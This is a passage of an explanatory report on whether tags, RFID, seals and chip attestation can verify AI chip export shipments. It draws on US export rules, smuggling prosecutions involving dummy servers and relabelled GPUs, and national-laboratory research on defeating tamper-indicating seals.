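# Hardware tags and the verification of AI chip shipments

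## What a check on a shipment has to establish

Data centres train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on advanced chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States restricts exports of these chips, but some still reach buyers who are not allowed to have them. Companies that ship ordinary goods keep count of them by attaching identifiers and reading them along the way. Can the same method show what a shipment of AI chips contains?

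A tag cannot by itself verify a shipment of chips. A tag is anything attached to an object or its packaging to identify it, such as a printed serial-number label, a barcode or a small radio device. A successful reading shows only that the tag is present. To conclude anything about the chips, an inspector also needs evidence that the tag is still on the object it belongs to, that the right chips went into that object at the start, and that nobody has removed them since.

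### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations, which assign the classification number 3A090 to advanced chips and 4A090 to computers that contain them. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can perform per second, weighted by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A second measure, performance density, relates TPP to the area of the chip. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of BIS's February 2025 correction to the 3A090 entry, lists TPP thresholds of 4800, 2400 and 1600, and density thresholds of 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6. Nvidia's H100 and H200, two common data-centre GPUs, each have a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the highest threshold.

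In its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed that its licensing guidance covers AI chips and other advanced computing items that contain them. A check therefore has to work for whole servers as well as loose chips.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. Until November 2026, sales to about 40 countries needed one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), as did sales anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. BIS used it to add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt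 in these five countries if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. BIS normally refuses licences for China, but in January 2026 it moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review.

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a place or user that the export authorisation does not allow. Its scale is uncertain. The research institute Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips in allegations from 2024 and 2025. Their combined computing power equalled that of almost 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of what China is thought to have imported legally or made at home. Some of the allegations are probably false or inflated, and other cases never came to light, so Epoch adjusts for both when estimating the real volume.

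### From the chip designer to the data centre

A chip can change hands several times before anyone switches it on. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that some end customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia. Others buy from server builders, such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which install the chips in complete machines. Others buy through distributors and resellers. A few large companies, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, dominate distribution. They rarely deal with the end customer and instead sell through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

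Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave much the same account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China and called the supply chain "complicated and vast", the Los Angeles Times reported in *I need to be more careful* (2026). According to Business Today's summary of his testimony, he said that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but can see very little of what happens after they resell the systems. He placed the problem with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang had an obvious interest in placing the problem far from Nvidia, but Grunewald, who has no such interest, had already described the usual route in similar terms in Transformer's *Chip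 location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor legally imports the GPUs into a third country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them, they go on to China, and the shell company disappears.

Legal responsibility also weakens along the same path. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, although warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask. Foreign resellers are liable too, but US officials may be unable to see their records without a foreign government's help. For this reason, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, calls for stronger and more consistent verification of intermediaries in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). This matters for tags because the company that attaches one loses control of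 it at the first sale, and every later holder has the time and privacy to remove it.

### What can carry an identifier

Chips travel inside larger equipment. Each chip sits with its memory on a GPU module, a board that plugs into a server. A typical AI server holds eight modules. Servers go into racks, the cabinets of a data centre, and into cartons or crates for transport. Smugglers sell these larger units too. In July 2025, Lee and Li relayed reports in DIGITIMES that ready-built racks, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, were on sale to data-centre vendors in China.

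An identifier on one of these units gives no direct information about the units inside it. A carton number can be linked to a server only through a packing record, and a server number to its eight particular GPUs only through a parts record. Honest owners also make these records out of date when they replace faulty GPUs. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a US computing centre physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 GPUs per year because of faults, or roughly five GPUs.

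The identifiers differ in what they attach to and how they work. A serial-number label is a printed number on a module, server or carton, and a barcode is a scanner-readable form of such a number. An RFID tag is a small radio device that returns a stored number or a cryptographic reply when a reader queries it. A seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened a container since the seal was applied, and it often carries its own number. A tracker is a powered device that reports its position, usually by satellite positioning and a mobile network. A modern AI chip holds a device key, which is a secret cryptographic key stored by the manufacturer. Once the chip has power, it can use this key to prove its identity.

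An identifier's binding is its link to the object it names. The binding is weak if someone can move the identifier to another object, as they can with a sticker. A key inside the silicon has a strong binding, but only to the chip itself. The key cannot be used during the journey because a chip in a sealed carton has no power.

### The chain of claims

When a reader beeps and an official concludes that a shipment is in order, the official has accepted a series of separate claims:

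1. The tag answers. A reader or a camera has picked up the expected number.
2. It is the genuine tag. Nobody has printed a second label, or programmed a second radio device, with the same number.
3. It is still on its original object. Nobody has peeled it off and put it on something else.
4. Nobody has opened or stripped the object since it was packed.
5. The object is what the record says it is: these chips, this many, and working.
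6. The object is in the declared place.
7. It remains there later, after the inspector has gone.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. A genuine tag may be on the wrong carton, and an untouched carton may contain scrap metal because the packer put it there. No improvement to the tag or the seal would help in the second case, because good tags and seals preserve whatever statement somebody made at packing, even a false one. An official who wants to infer a carton's contents from the outside therefore has to trust the packer or have someone trustworthy present at the packing.

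The alternative is to open the object and test the chips, which makes most of the reasoning about tags unnecessary. Inspectors would still need a record, because they can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. The existing records are patchy. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments, not what a site holds today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One scheme for approved data centres required logs and reports twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished it, according to Holland & Knight.

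A register also has to be complete, because nobody will notice that a chip is missing if it was never registered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that both simple and sophisticated location checks depend on a secure supply chain, and proposes registering the main production facilities, tracking their output and inspecting the factories. The paper is about international treaties, where a state might produce chips in secret, so its proposals go well beyond what export enforcement requires.

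### A carton that should hold eight GPUs

Contents verification is evidence that the declared chips are physically present, in the declared number and in working order. To see how much of this the usual checks establish, suppose a carton reaches a warehouse with paperwork that lists one server and eight GPUs and gives the serial numbers of all nine. The carton has a barcode, an RFID tag and a seal on the outside.

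If an inspector scans a carton's barcode and the number matches the paperwork, this shows only that a carton in the warehouse has a label with the right number. Anyone with a printer could have made the label. The scan is still worth doing because it catches honest mistakes, such as a misrouted carton, and identifies the record to consult.

The next check is the RFID read. If the tag returns only a stored number, the inspector learns about as much as from the barcode, but faster and without having to see the label. If the tag gives a cryptographic reply, the inspector has good evidence that the tag is genuine, because a copy would lack the secret needed to produce that reply. Even then, the server may not be in the carton with the tag.

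An intact seal is evidence that no one has opened the carton since it was sealed, provided that the seal is genuine and the inspector can recognize tampering. If the server builder applied the seal, it covers the journey from the factory, but if a reseller applied it last week, it covers only the time since then. In either case, it doesn't show how many GPUs, if any, the builder installed.

The inspector then breaks the seal, opens the carton and takes the lid off the server, which gives the first direct evidence of the contents. The inspector can count eight modules and compare their serial-number labels with the list, and would easily notice an empty chassis or a pile of bricks. In many servers, though, large heat sinks cover the chips, so the inspector sees mainly metal fins and stickers, and a dummy can look real. US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment that three men linked to Supermicro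 used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to get past inspections. Once the seal is broken, the shipment has less protection for the rest of the journey unless the inspector applies a new seal and records its number.

Finally, the inspector connects the server to power and queries one of the GPUs. The chip responds with an attestation, a signed reply that proves it holds its device key and reports its configuration. This is much stronger evidence than a sticker, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation. Running a short computation would also show that the chip works. But the result covers only one GPU. If four of the eight were dummies, an inspector who picked one at random would miss the fraud half the time. The inspector has verified the carton's contents only when all eight GPUs have replied, each with a different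 key that matches the record, and the result applies only to that hour in that warehouse.

US rules already include a test of this general kind. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200-class sales to China, requires every shipment to go through an independent US laboratory before export. The laboratory confirms the technical capabilities in the licence application, including TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, and may do so on a representative sample that it chooses itself. This is good evidence of the type of chip but weaker evidence of the number, and it doesn't cover what happens after the shipment leaves the US. From then on, tags, seals and paperwork, all of which have gaps, connect the buyer's carton to the laboratory's findings.

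### Location, end user and end use

A shipment can be unlawful even if its contents have been verified. Avellar and Grunewald divide the verification of export controls into three parts: end location (whether the chips are still where the authorisation allows), end user (who has acquired them or has access to them) and end use (what the computing power is for). Verifying the contents is separate from all three. Eight genuine, working GPUs in a smuggler's warehouse in Shenzhen would pass every test in the example above. A tracker might also correctly place a carton in Kuala Lumpur weeks after someone had removed the GPUs from it.

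The end user can matter even when the location is certain. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS restated that a sale to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever the company is. Two identical servers in the same data centre could therefore differ in whether they were legally exported, because their buyers have different owners. The evidence of who owns a buyer is in company registers and contracts.

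A tag is even less able to record end use. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad and never import a chip. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 94 servers like the one in the carton would hold that many. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also applies if the use changes after export, whether or not the present holder took part in the original sale. An operator that signs a new customer can therefore need a licence for servers that have not moved since they were installed.

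## Dummy servers and relabelled GPUs in smuggling cases

When a tag is only weakly bound to its hardware, smugglers can put a real server's identity on a dummy, so that an inspector counts a machine that has already left the country. They can also remove the identity from real chips and ship them as something else. Prosecutors in New York and Texas have described both methods, and customs officers in Malaysia have found AI servers shipped under a false description.

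### The case against Liaw, Chang and Sun

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men linked to the server builder Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment refers to the company only as a US manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed the connection the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

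The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro allegedly assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, and nobody involved had an export licence for this, according to prosecutors. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

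Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion figure measures sales to Company-1, not the value of diverted servers. At $400,000 per server, roughly the value in a Malaysian seizure described below, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,000 servers and $510 million about 1,300. These counts are only rough because prices vary a lot with the GPUs inside.

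Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. When Sun pleaded guilty, Chang had not appeared in court. Supermicro maintains that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

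Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due to start in November (Fortune, 2026), but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). Sun's guilty plea on four counts doesn't prove the case against the other two defendants, and the details of the inspections below are still allegations.

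### The company's own audit

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. According to Nonproarchive's summary of the prosecutors' account, Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

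For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse that Company-1 rented with dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of these dummies over the whole scheme, while the real servers were already in China.

An auditor in such a warehouse could count the machines and compare their labels with Supermicro's sales records. If everything matched, the auditor would know that the warehouse held the right number of objects that looked like servers and had the right numbers on their labels. The auditor would have to trust the objects' appearance and labels to conclude that Supermicro had built and sold these particular ones.

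According to KION, prosecutors say that Sun gave photos and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor who was away from the site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Pictures from the company under audit are much weaker evidence than a visit, because the photographer can leave things out of the frame or film the same row of servers twice.

Whether opening a server would have exposed the fraud depends on how good the replicas were, and prosecutors describe them only as non-working. Even a convincing replica could not have produced an attestation when someone connected it to power. Supermicro was well placed to make both checks because it had built the real machines and could have sent an engineer who knew what belonged inside them.

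The auditors could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. AI servers earn money only when they are running, so a company that leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes needs a good explanation. A delayed data centre would be one, and the false leases would have made it more believable. But an auditor can check a lease by visiting the building and asking the landlord and the electricity supplier about it. Several thousand eight-GPU servers need tens of megawatts, and a power supply that large is much harder to fake than a lease.

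None of these checks works if the auditor is helping the smugglers. If the allegation about the "friendly" auditor is true, Supermicro also needed someone whom neither the sales staff nor the customer had chosen, with the authority to keep a hold in place until the servers passed the checks.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

BIS also conducts its own end-use checks, in which its officers visit a company before or after shipment to confirm that goods are where and with whom they should be. A check after shipment is also called a post-shipment verification, and Company-1 was due for one in December 2025.

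Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the dummies from the August audit and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies. They then repacked everything in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the U.S. Department of Justice published stills from the footage. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

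It is unclear where the stickers came from. The department says only that they were removed and attached, but Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the labels and serial numbers came off the real machines. Alternatively, the dummies may have kept their numbers from August, and the two men may have been replacing them with the numbers that the Commerce officer would look for.

The origin of the stickers affects what the officer could have noticed. If they came from the real servers, they were genuine Supermicro labels, and only traces of glue or heat could have revealed the transfer. If someone had printed them, comparing them with a known Supermicro label might have revealed the forgery. If the dummies' numbers had changed since August, close-up photographs from the two visits might have shown the same scratched case with two different numbers, but the company and BIS would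 have had to share their inspection records.

Like the company's auditors in August, the officer could tell from the labels on the boxes or the machines inside only that the numbers matched the records. The officer could have settled the matter by picking some servers at random, rather than letting the host choose, and having them switched on. The host could have a legitimate reason to refuse, since a warehouse may not have a suitable power supply. In that case, the officer could open the selected servers on the spot, or seal them and accompany them to a data centre for testing.

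The Justice Department said in its announcement that the group staged the dummies in an attempt to pass the BIS inspection, but it did not say that the attempt worked. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later, on 17 March 2026. Some of their most striking evidence came from cameras that recorded the preparation of the dummies, which an officer who arrived afterwards could not have seen.

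### Would an RFID sticker have changed the result?

If Supermicro had put an ordinary RFID sticker with a stored number on every server, the smugglers could have softened the glue with a hair dryer and moved the stickers to the dummies, as they did with the printed labels. An RFID reader in the warehouse would then have picked up the expected numbers, and the inventory would have matched.

The tags might even have made the fraud easier. An auditor has to stand in front of a machine to read its printed serial number. With a radio reader, an auditor could take stock of many closed cartons from the aisle and might never see a server. This saves a lot of time when the servers are genuine, but in this warehouse it would have removed one of the few chances to notice a fake.

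Tags that gave a cryptographic reply would have been somewhat better. The smugglers could not have copied them, so they would have had to remove the original tags before the servers left for China. They had a good opportunity, because the logistics company was already repacking the servers in unmarked boxes. Once moved to the dummy servers, the tags would still have given the correct replies.

The best argument for such tags is that they would have made the fraud more work. Smugglers would have needed time to move each extra identifier, and anyone who helped could have become a witness. But the profits would easily justify the work. If moving a tag took five minutes per server, two people could move the tags on 3,000 servers in about three working weeks. At $400,000 each, those servers would be worth $1.2 billion.

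A tag designed to break when peeled off would have been harder for the smugglers to get around. They would have had to remove it undamaged, obtain a replacement or explain why it no longer worked. Even so, Supermicro would have needed to keep replacement tags from its own sales staff and to open any server whose tag had failed. Prosecutors allege that insiders got shipping holds lifted, so those insiders might also have been able to get a few thousand faulty tags excused.

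An RFID tag also would not have shown that the servers were in China, because it responds only to a nearby reader and Supermicro had no readers at its customers' secret destinations. A hidden tracker would have been more likely to reveal the location, provided that nobody found it during repacking. An ordinary RFID sticker, with or without cryptography, would almost certainly not have changed the outcome of either inspection. The inspectors would have learned far more from connecting a few randomly chosen servers to power than from thousands of successful tag readings.

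### Operation Gatekeeper

The dummy servers in the New York case allegedly replaced real ones that had already gone to China in unmarked boxes. In Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation centred on Texas, prosecutors say a group relabelled real GPUs with a new brand name.

The Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In one part of the case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

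Prosecutors allege that another man, Fanyue "Tom" Gong, had GPUs relabelled. They say his associates obtained the GPUs through straw purchasers, who claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that did not require a licence. The GPUs then allegedly went to several US warehouses, where people working for Gong replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. According to Click2Houston (2025), the warehouses were in the New York and New Jersey area.

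An official who looked at one of these packages would have found that the label matched the paperwork, but the same people had produced both, so the match was not evidence of what was inside. To discover the substitution, the official would have had to open the package and recognise the hardware, or have someone power up a GPU. Changing a chip's label does not change its device key, so the key could still have been used to prove that a chip sold as a SANDKYAN part was an Nvidia GPU.

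In both cases, the people moving the chips arranged to have them inspected directly instead of relying on labels, while officials received only a false description. Hsu travelled from Houston to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect a batch in person, according to Covering Katy, and then sent shipping papers that falsely described the chips as "Computer Servers". The batch went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without the required licence. In the related case, a third man, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped to recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong. Prosecutors say he agreed to direct these inspectors not to mention China.

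US Commerce Department agents halted a shipment of 32 "chips" in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, Covering Katy reported. These may have been baseboards, which are circuit boards that each carry several GPUs. The Wire China found in court documents that Hsu had ordered 300 baseboards from Lenovo for $55.6 million, with 32 due in the first delivery. The 300 baseboards held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or eight GPUs each. If the agents stopped that first delivery, it contained 256 GPUs rather than 32. An inspector who confuses baseboards with GPUs could miscount by a factor of eight even when every label is accurate.

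The Justice Department did not explain what had led agents to the goods when it announced the case, but the court documents describe a good deal of evidence besides the goods themselves. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Investigators can compare such payments with the seller's order and the export declaration, and relabelling the GPUs does not change the payment or the order. After federal authorities detained some goods, Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story to get those goods released, which suggests that the false labels and papers were no longer enough.

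The workers would probably have removed a factory-fitted RFID tag along with the Nvidia label. A reader at the port would then have detected no signal, as an officer would expect with generic computer parts. The officer would have had to know already that the package contained GPUs to find this suspicious. A tag would have helped only if the workers had failed to find or remove it, because its signal would then have contradicted the declaration and given the officer a good reason to open the package.

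### The servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

In the Malaysian case, the paperwork falsely declared whole servers as electronic components. On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

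In the accounts that Malaysian customs gave to reporters, the deception was the false declaration. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* misleadingly describes the chips as "hidden inside 30 servers", although AI chips normally sit inside servers. In June, officers at the same airport had found goods that really were concealed, 4,760 cartridges of vape liquid inside computer casings, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

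Customs officials said an inspection led to the October discovery but did not disclose what had prompted the inspection. They may have had a lead, because on 5 June officers had seized 72 AI servers, declared as "computer components", in the same free trade zone. Officials suspect that one network was behind both shipments. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that they link the network to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures account for almost all of that sum.

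The two shipments also show that the number of servers is a poor guide to their contents. Customs valued the 30 servers in October at 49.5 million ringgit (about $12.1 million), or about 1.65 million ringgit each, and the 72 servers in June at 52.9 million ringgit, or about 0.73 million each. The October servers may have held newer GPUs or more of them, but differences in how customs valued the goods could also explain the gap.

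Finding the chips showed that "electronic components" was a misleading description, but not where the servers were going or who would use them. AFP's *Malaysia foils $12 mn AI chip smuggling bid* reports that officials withheld the servers' exact origin, the chips' place of manufacture and the destination. They also called in the Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation. China is a plausible destination, but Malaysian customs has not named China.

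## RFID tags and tamper-evident seals

The smugglers in the New York and Texas cases allegedly had to get past only printed labels. Shippers of other valuable or dangerous goods also use RFID tags and seals. Researchers at US national laboratories have spent decades trying to defeat both, mainly to protect nuclear material, and much of what they learned applies to cartons of servers.

### How a passive RFID tag works

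A passive RFID tag consists of a tiny chip and a flat antenna, with no battery. The antenna collects enough energy from a reader's radio waves to power the chip. In the long-range type common in warehouses, the chip then varies how strongly the antenna reflects the waves, and the reader decodes these variations into the number stored on the chip. Without a battery, a tag can last for years and cost very little, but it transmits nothing unless a reader is nearby.

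How close a reader must be to an RFID tag depends mainly on the radio frequency. Tags like those in contactless bank cards work within a few centimetres, while ultra-high-frequency warehouse tags work at several metres in good conditions. Metal reflects radio waves, so a closed metal box blocks the signal, and a tag stuck flat on a metal surface works poorly unless a spacer separates the two.

Engineers from the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories used this blocking effect in January 2008, when they tested passive tags at an enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. *Evaluation of a RF-Based Approach for Tracking UF6 Cylinders* (Pickett, Younkin and colleagues, 2008) describes the test, in which the tags travelled on steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that such plants process. Many commercial tags had failed in earlier tests, typically because of the heat,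 so a vendor built a protective case that still allowed the tags to be read from at least two metres away. The team placed antennas near the entrance, an autoclave (a large oven that heats the cylinder), a scale and the exit. Closing the autoclave's metal door cut off the tag's signal, and the software then started a clock, which ran until the door opened and the signal returned. For one cylinder, the clock recorded 8 hours and 11 minutes, compared with 8 hours and 15 minutes in the operators' handwritten log.

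A missing signal is weak evidence that an object has gone. It was informative here only because everyone already knew where the cylinder was. A tag that was broken or wrapped in foil would also have produced no signal. Faulty tags left gaps in two of the eleven runs for which the operators kept a log. The antenna at the scale also sometimes stopped detecting a cylinder that was still there, and the software had to filter out very brief appearances and disappearances.

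AI servers have metal cases, so an RFID reader in the aisle usually couldn't read a tag on a GPU module inside. Some signal leaks through the ventilation holes, but each server model would have to be tested to see whether it is enough. A tag on the outside of the case or on a cardboard carton is much easier to read, but someone could remove the GPUs without touching it.

### What each kind of tag can prove

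Warner and Johnston (2010), in *Why RFID Tags Offer Poor Security*, describe ordinary RFID tags as devices that transmit a fixed, "supposedly unique" serial number. When a reader receives the number, it may have come from the expected tag or from something else transmitting the same number. An attacker can copy the number because an ordinary tag sends it to any compatible reader. Warner and Johnston add that an attacker can tamper with the reader or send it false signals from a distance, in which case there may be no tag in the warehouse.

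A tag that gives a cryptographic reply is much harder to copy. The reader sends it a fresh random number, called a challenge. The tag combines the challenge with a secret key and returns the result, which the inspector's system compares with its own calculation. A recording of an old reply is useless because the next challenge will be different. A correct reply is evidence that the tag is genuine, as long as nobody has leaked the keys. Someone has to load a key into every tag and control access to the copies. Pickett and colleagues expected that managing keys for international inspectors might need further development. An attacker may also be able to forward the challenge to the genuine tag in another building and send back its reply.

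Neither design stops a person from moving the tag. In Schuman (2005), *Can RFID Be Made Tamper Proof?*, Peter Atherton of the vendor Mikoh, who was promoting a tamper-proof alternative, says that ordinary RFID labels have "no physical security in them at all". Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), who were not selling labels, agree. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, they report that they had demonstrated that RFID tags are easy to move between objects and to counterfeit, and that tag readers are easy to fool.

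Breakable tags are designed to stop working if someone tries to transfer them to another object. Peeling one off tears the antenna or cuts its connection to the tag's chip, so a working tag is evidence that nobody has moved it. If the tag also has a secret key, a single reading is evidence both that it is genuine and that it is still in its original place. A tag glued across the edge of a server's lid also acts as a seal, because opening the lid breaks it. But rough handling can break the tag too, so a failed reading could result from either a forklift accident or a theft.

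None of these designs measures the contents. A tag's reply depends only on what is in its memory, whether it has the right key and whether its antenna is intact. Removing the GPUs changes none of these, and fifty loose tags could appear in the inventory as fifty servers.

### Attacks on 244 seals

Tags and seals depend on each other. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, point out that a security tag has to reveal tampering, or someone could move it undetected, and that a seal needs a serial number or other fingerprint, or someone could replace it with a new one.

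Roger Johnston led a Vulnerability Assessment Team that tried to defeat seals, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory. A seal does not have to be strong, because it is meant to record an opening rather than prevent one, so cutting it off does not count as a defeat. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then close it again, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing.

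Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reports results for 244 seals, from simple mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones. About 19 per cent of them had a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Johnston's team developed 393 different attacks and defeated every seal. A practised person working alone with low-tech tools needed a median of 43 seconds for the fastest attack on each seal. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5, and repeating the attack on another seal of the same design cost 9 cents. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of the attack, but often much longer to master it.

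More expensive seals took hardly any longer to defeat, so a server company could not solve the problem just by buying them. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.10, and each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds on average.

To judge whether its attacks would fool a real inspector, the team used the inspection procedure from the field where there was one, and otherwise the manufacturer's recommended procedure or one it considered typical. It confirmed only 7 per cent of the attacks, or about 28, in rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors. It tested another 7 per cent less formally. For 22 per cent, users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30 per cent a briefing was enough to convince them. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team relied on its own judgement because it had no user or application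 to test against.

The claim that all 244 seals can be defeated is therefore less certain than the precise attack times suggest. Sponsors rarely paid for thorough blind tests, and people who have just heard a clever attack explained may be too quick to accept that they would have missed it. But Johnston and Garcia note that managers often send their best inspectors to tests, where they are on high alert, so a typical inspector on a normal day might do worse. The attack times are probably a fair guide to what a practised smuggler could do, but the results are much weaker evidence of how often an inspector would catch the smuggler.

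Many of the attacks left traces. In an earlier set of 289 defeats on 198 designs, Johnston and Garcia classified each defeat by how close an inspection it could survive. The classes ranged from defeats that fooled an inspector following the normal procedure to defeats that survived state-of-the-art forensic analysis. Only about 15 per cent were in the hardest class, for which the team knew of no method of detection. Johnston also found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 per cent of the 393 attacks, usually changes to how people install and inspect the seal. He recommends that inspectors practise on samples of attacked seals. For AI servers, cheap seals and inspectors trained this way may be a better purchase than expensive seals.

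Johnston also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the start and erases it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. Johnston and colleagues built an anti-evidence seal called the Time Trap from less than $8 worth of parts. When it detects an opening, it displays the time and a secret code for that minute, and erases the codes for all later times. An intruder can't make a convincing replacement because only the inspectors know which code the display should show when they open the container themselves. The idea is attractive, but its inventors are the ones vouching for it, and Johnston gives no attack times for the prototypes to compare with those for conventional seals.

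Even a good seal has to be closed properly on the right box. Johnston and colleagues warn that treaty inspectors may be allowed only to watch while the facility's staff handle the seals, and that the staff could leave a seal slightly open, or palm it and install another. The researchers call this a "backwards" security problem, because the suspected cheater owns the building and the inspectors are usually outside. Export enforcement has the same problem. Company-1 in the New York case had its warehouse to itself between inspections, so it would have had far more than 43 seconds per seal.

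Johnston's opinion had hardened by 2014, when he wrote in *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions* that he had seen no evidence that current tags and seals were useful beyond "security theater". That goes further than his team's results, which show that skilled attackers can defeat seals but do not rule out that seals deter or catch some people. In an earlier announcement of the team's work, Los Alamos National Laboratory said more moderately that a defeatable seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed.

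### The container trials

Between 2004 and 2009, the US Department of Homeland Security spent about $60 million on four projects to improve on the seals used on shipping containers. A bolt seal on the door can stay intact while a thief removes the whole door or cuts through the roof, so the department wanted devices that would raise an alarm when someone entered a container. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the work in *Supply Chain Security* (2010).

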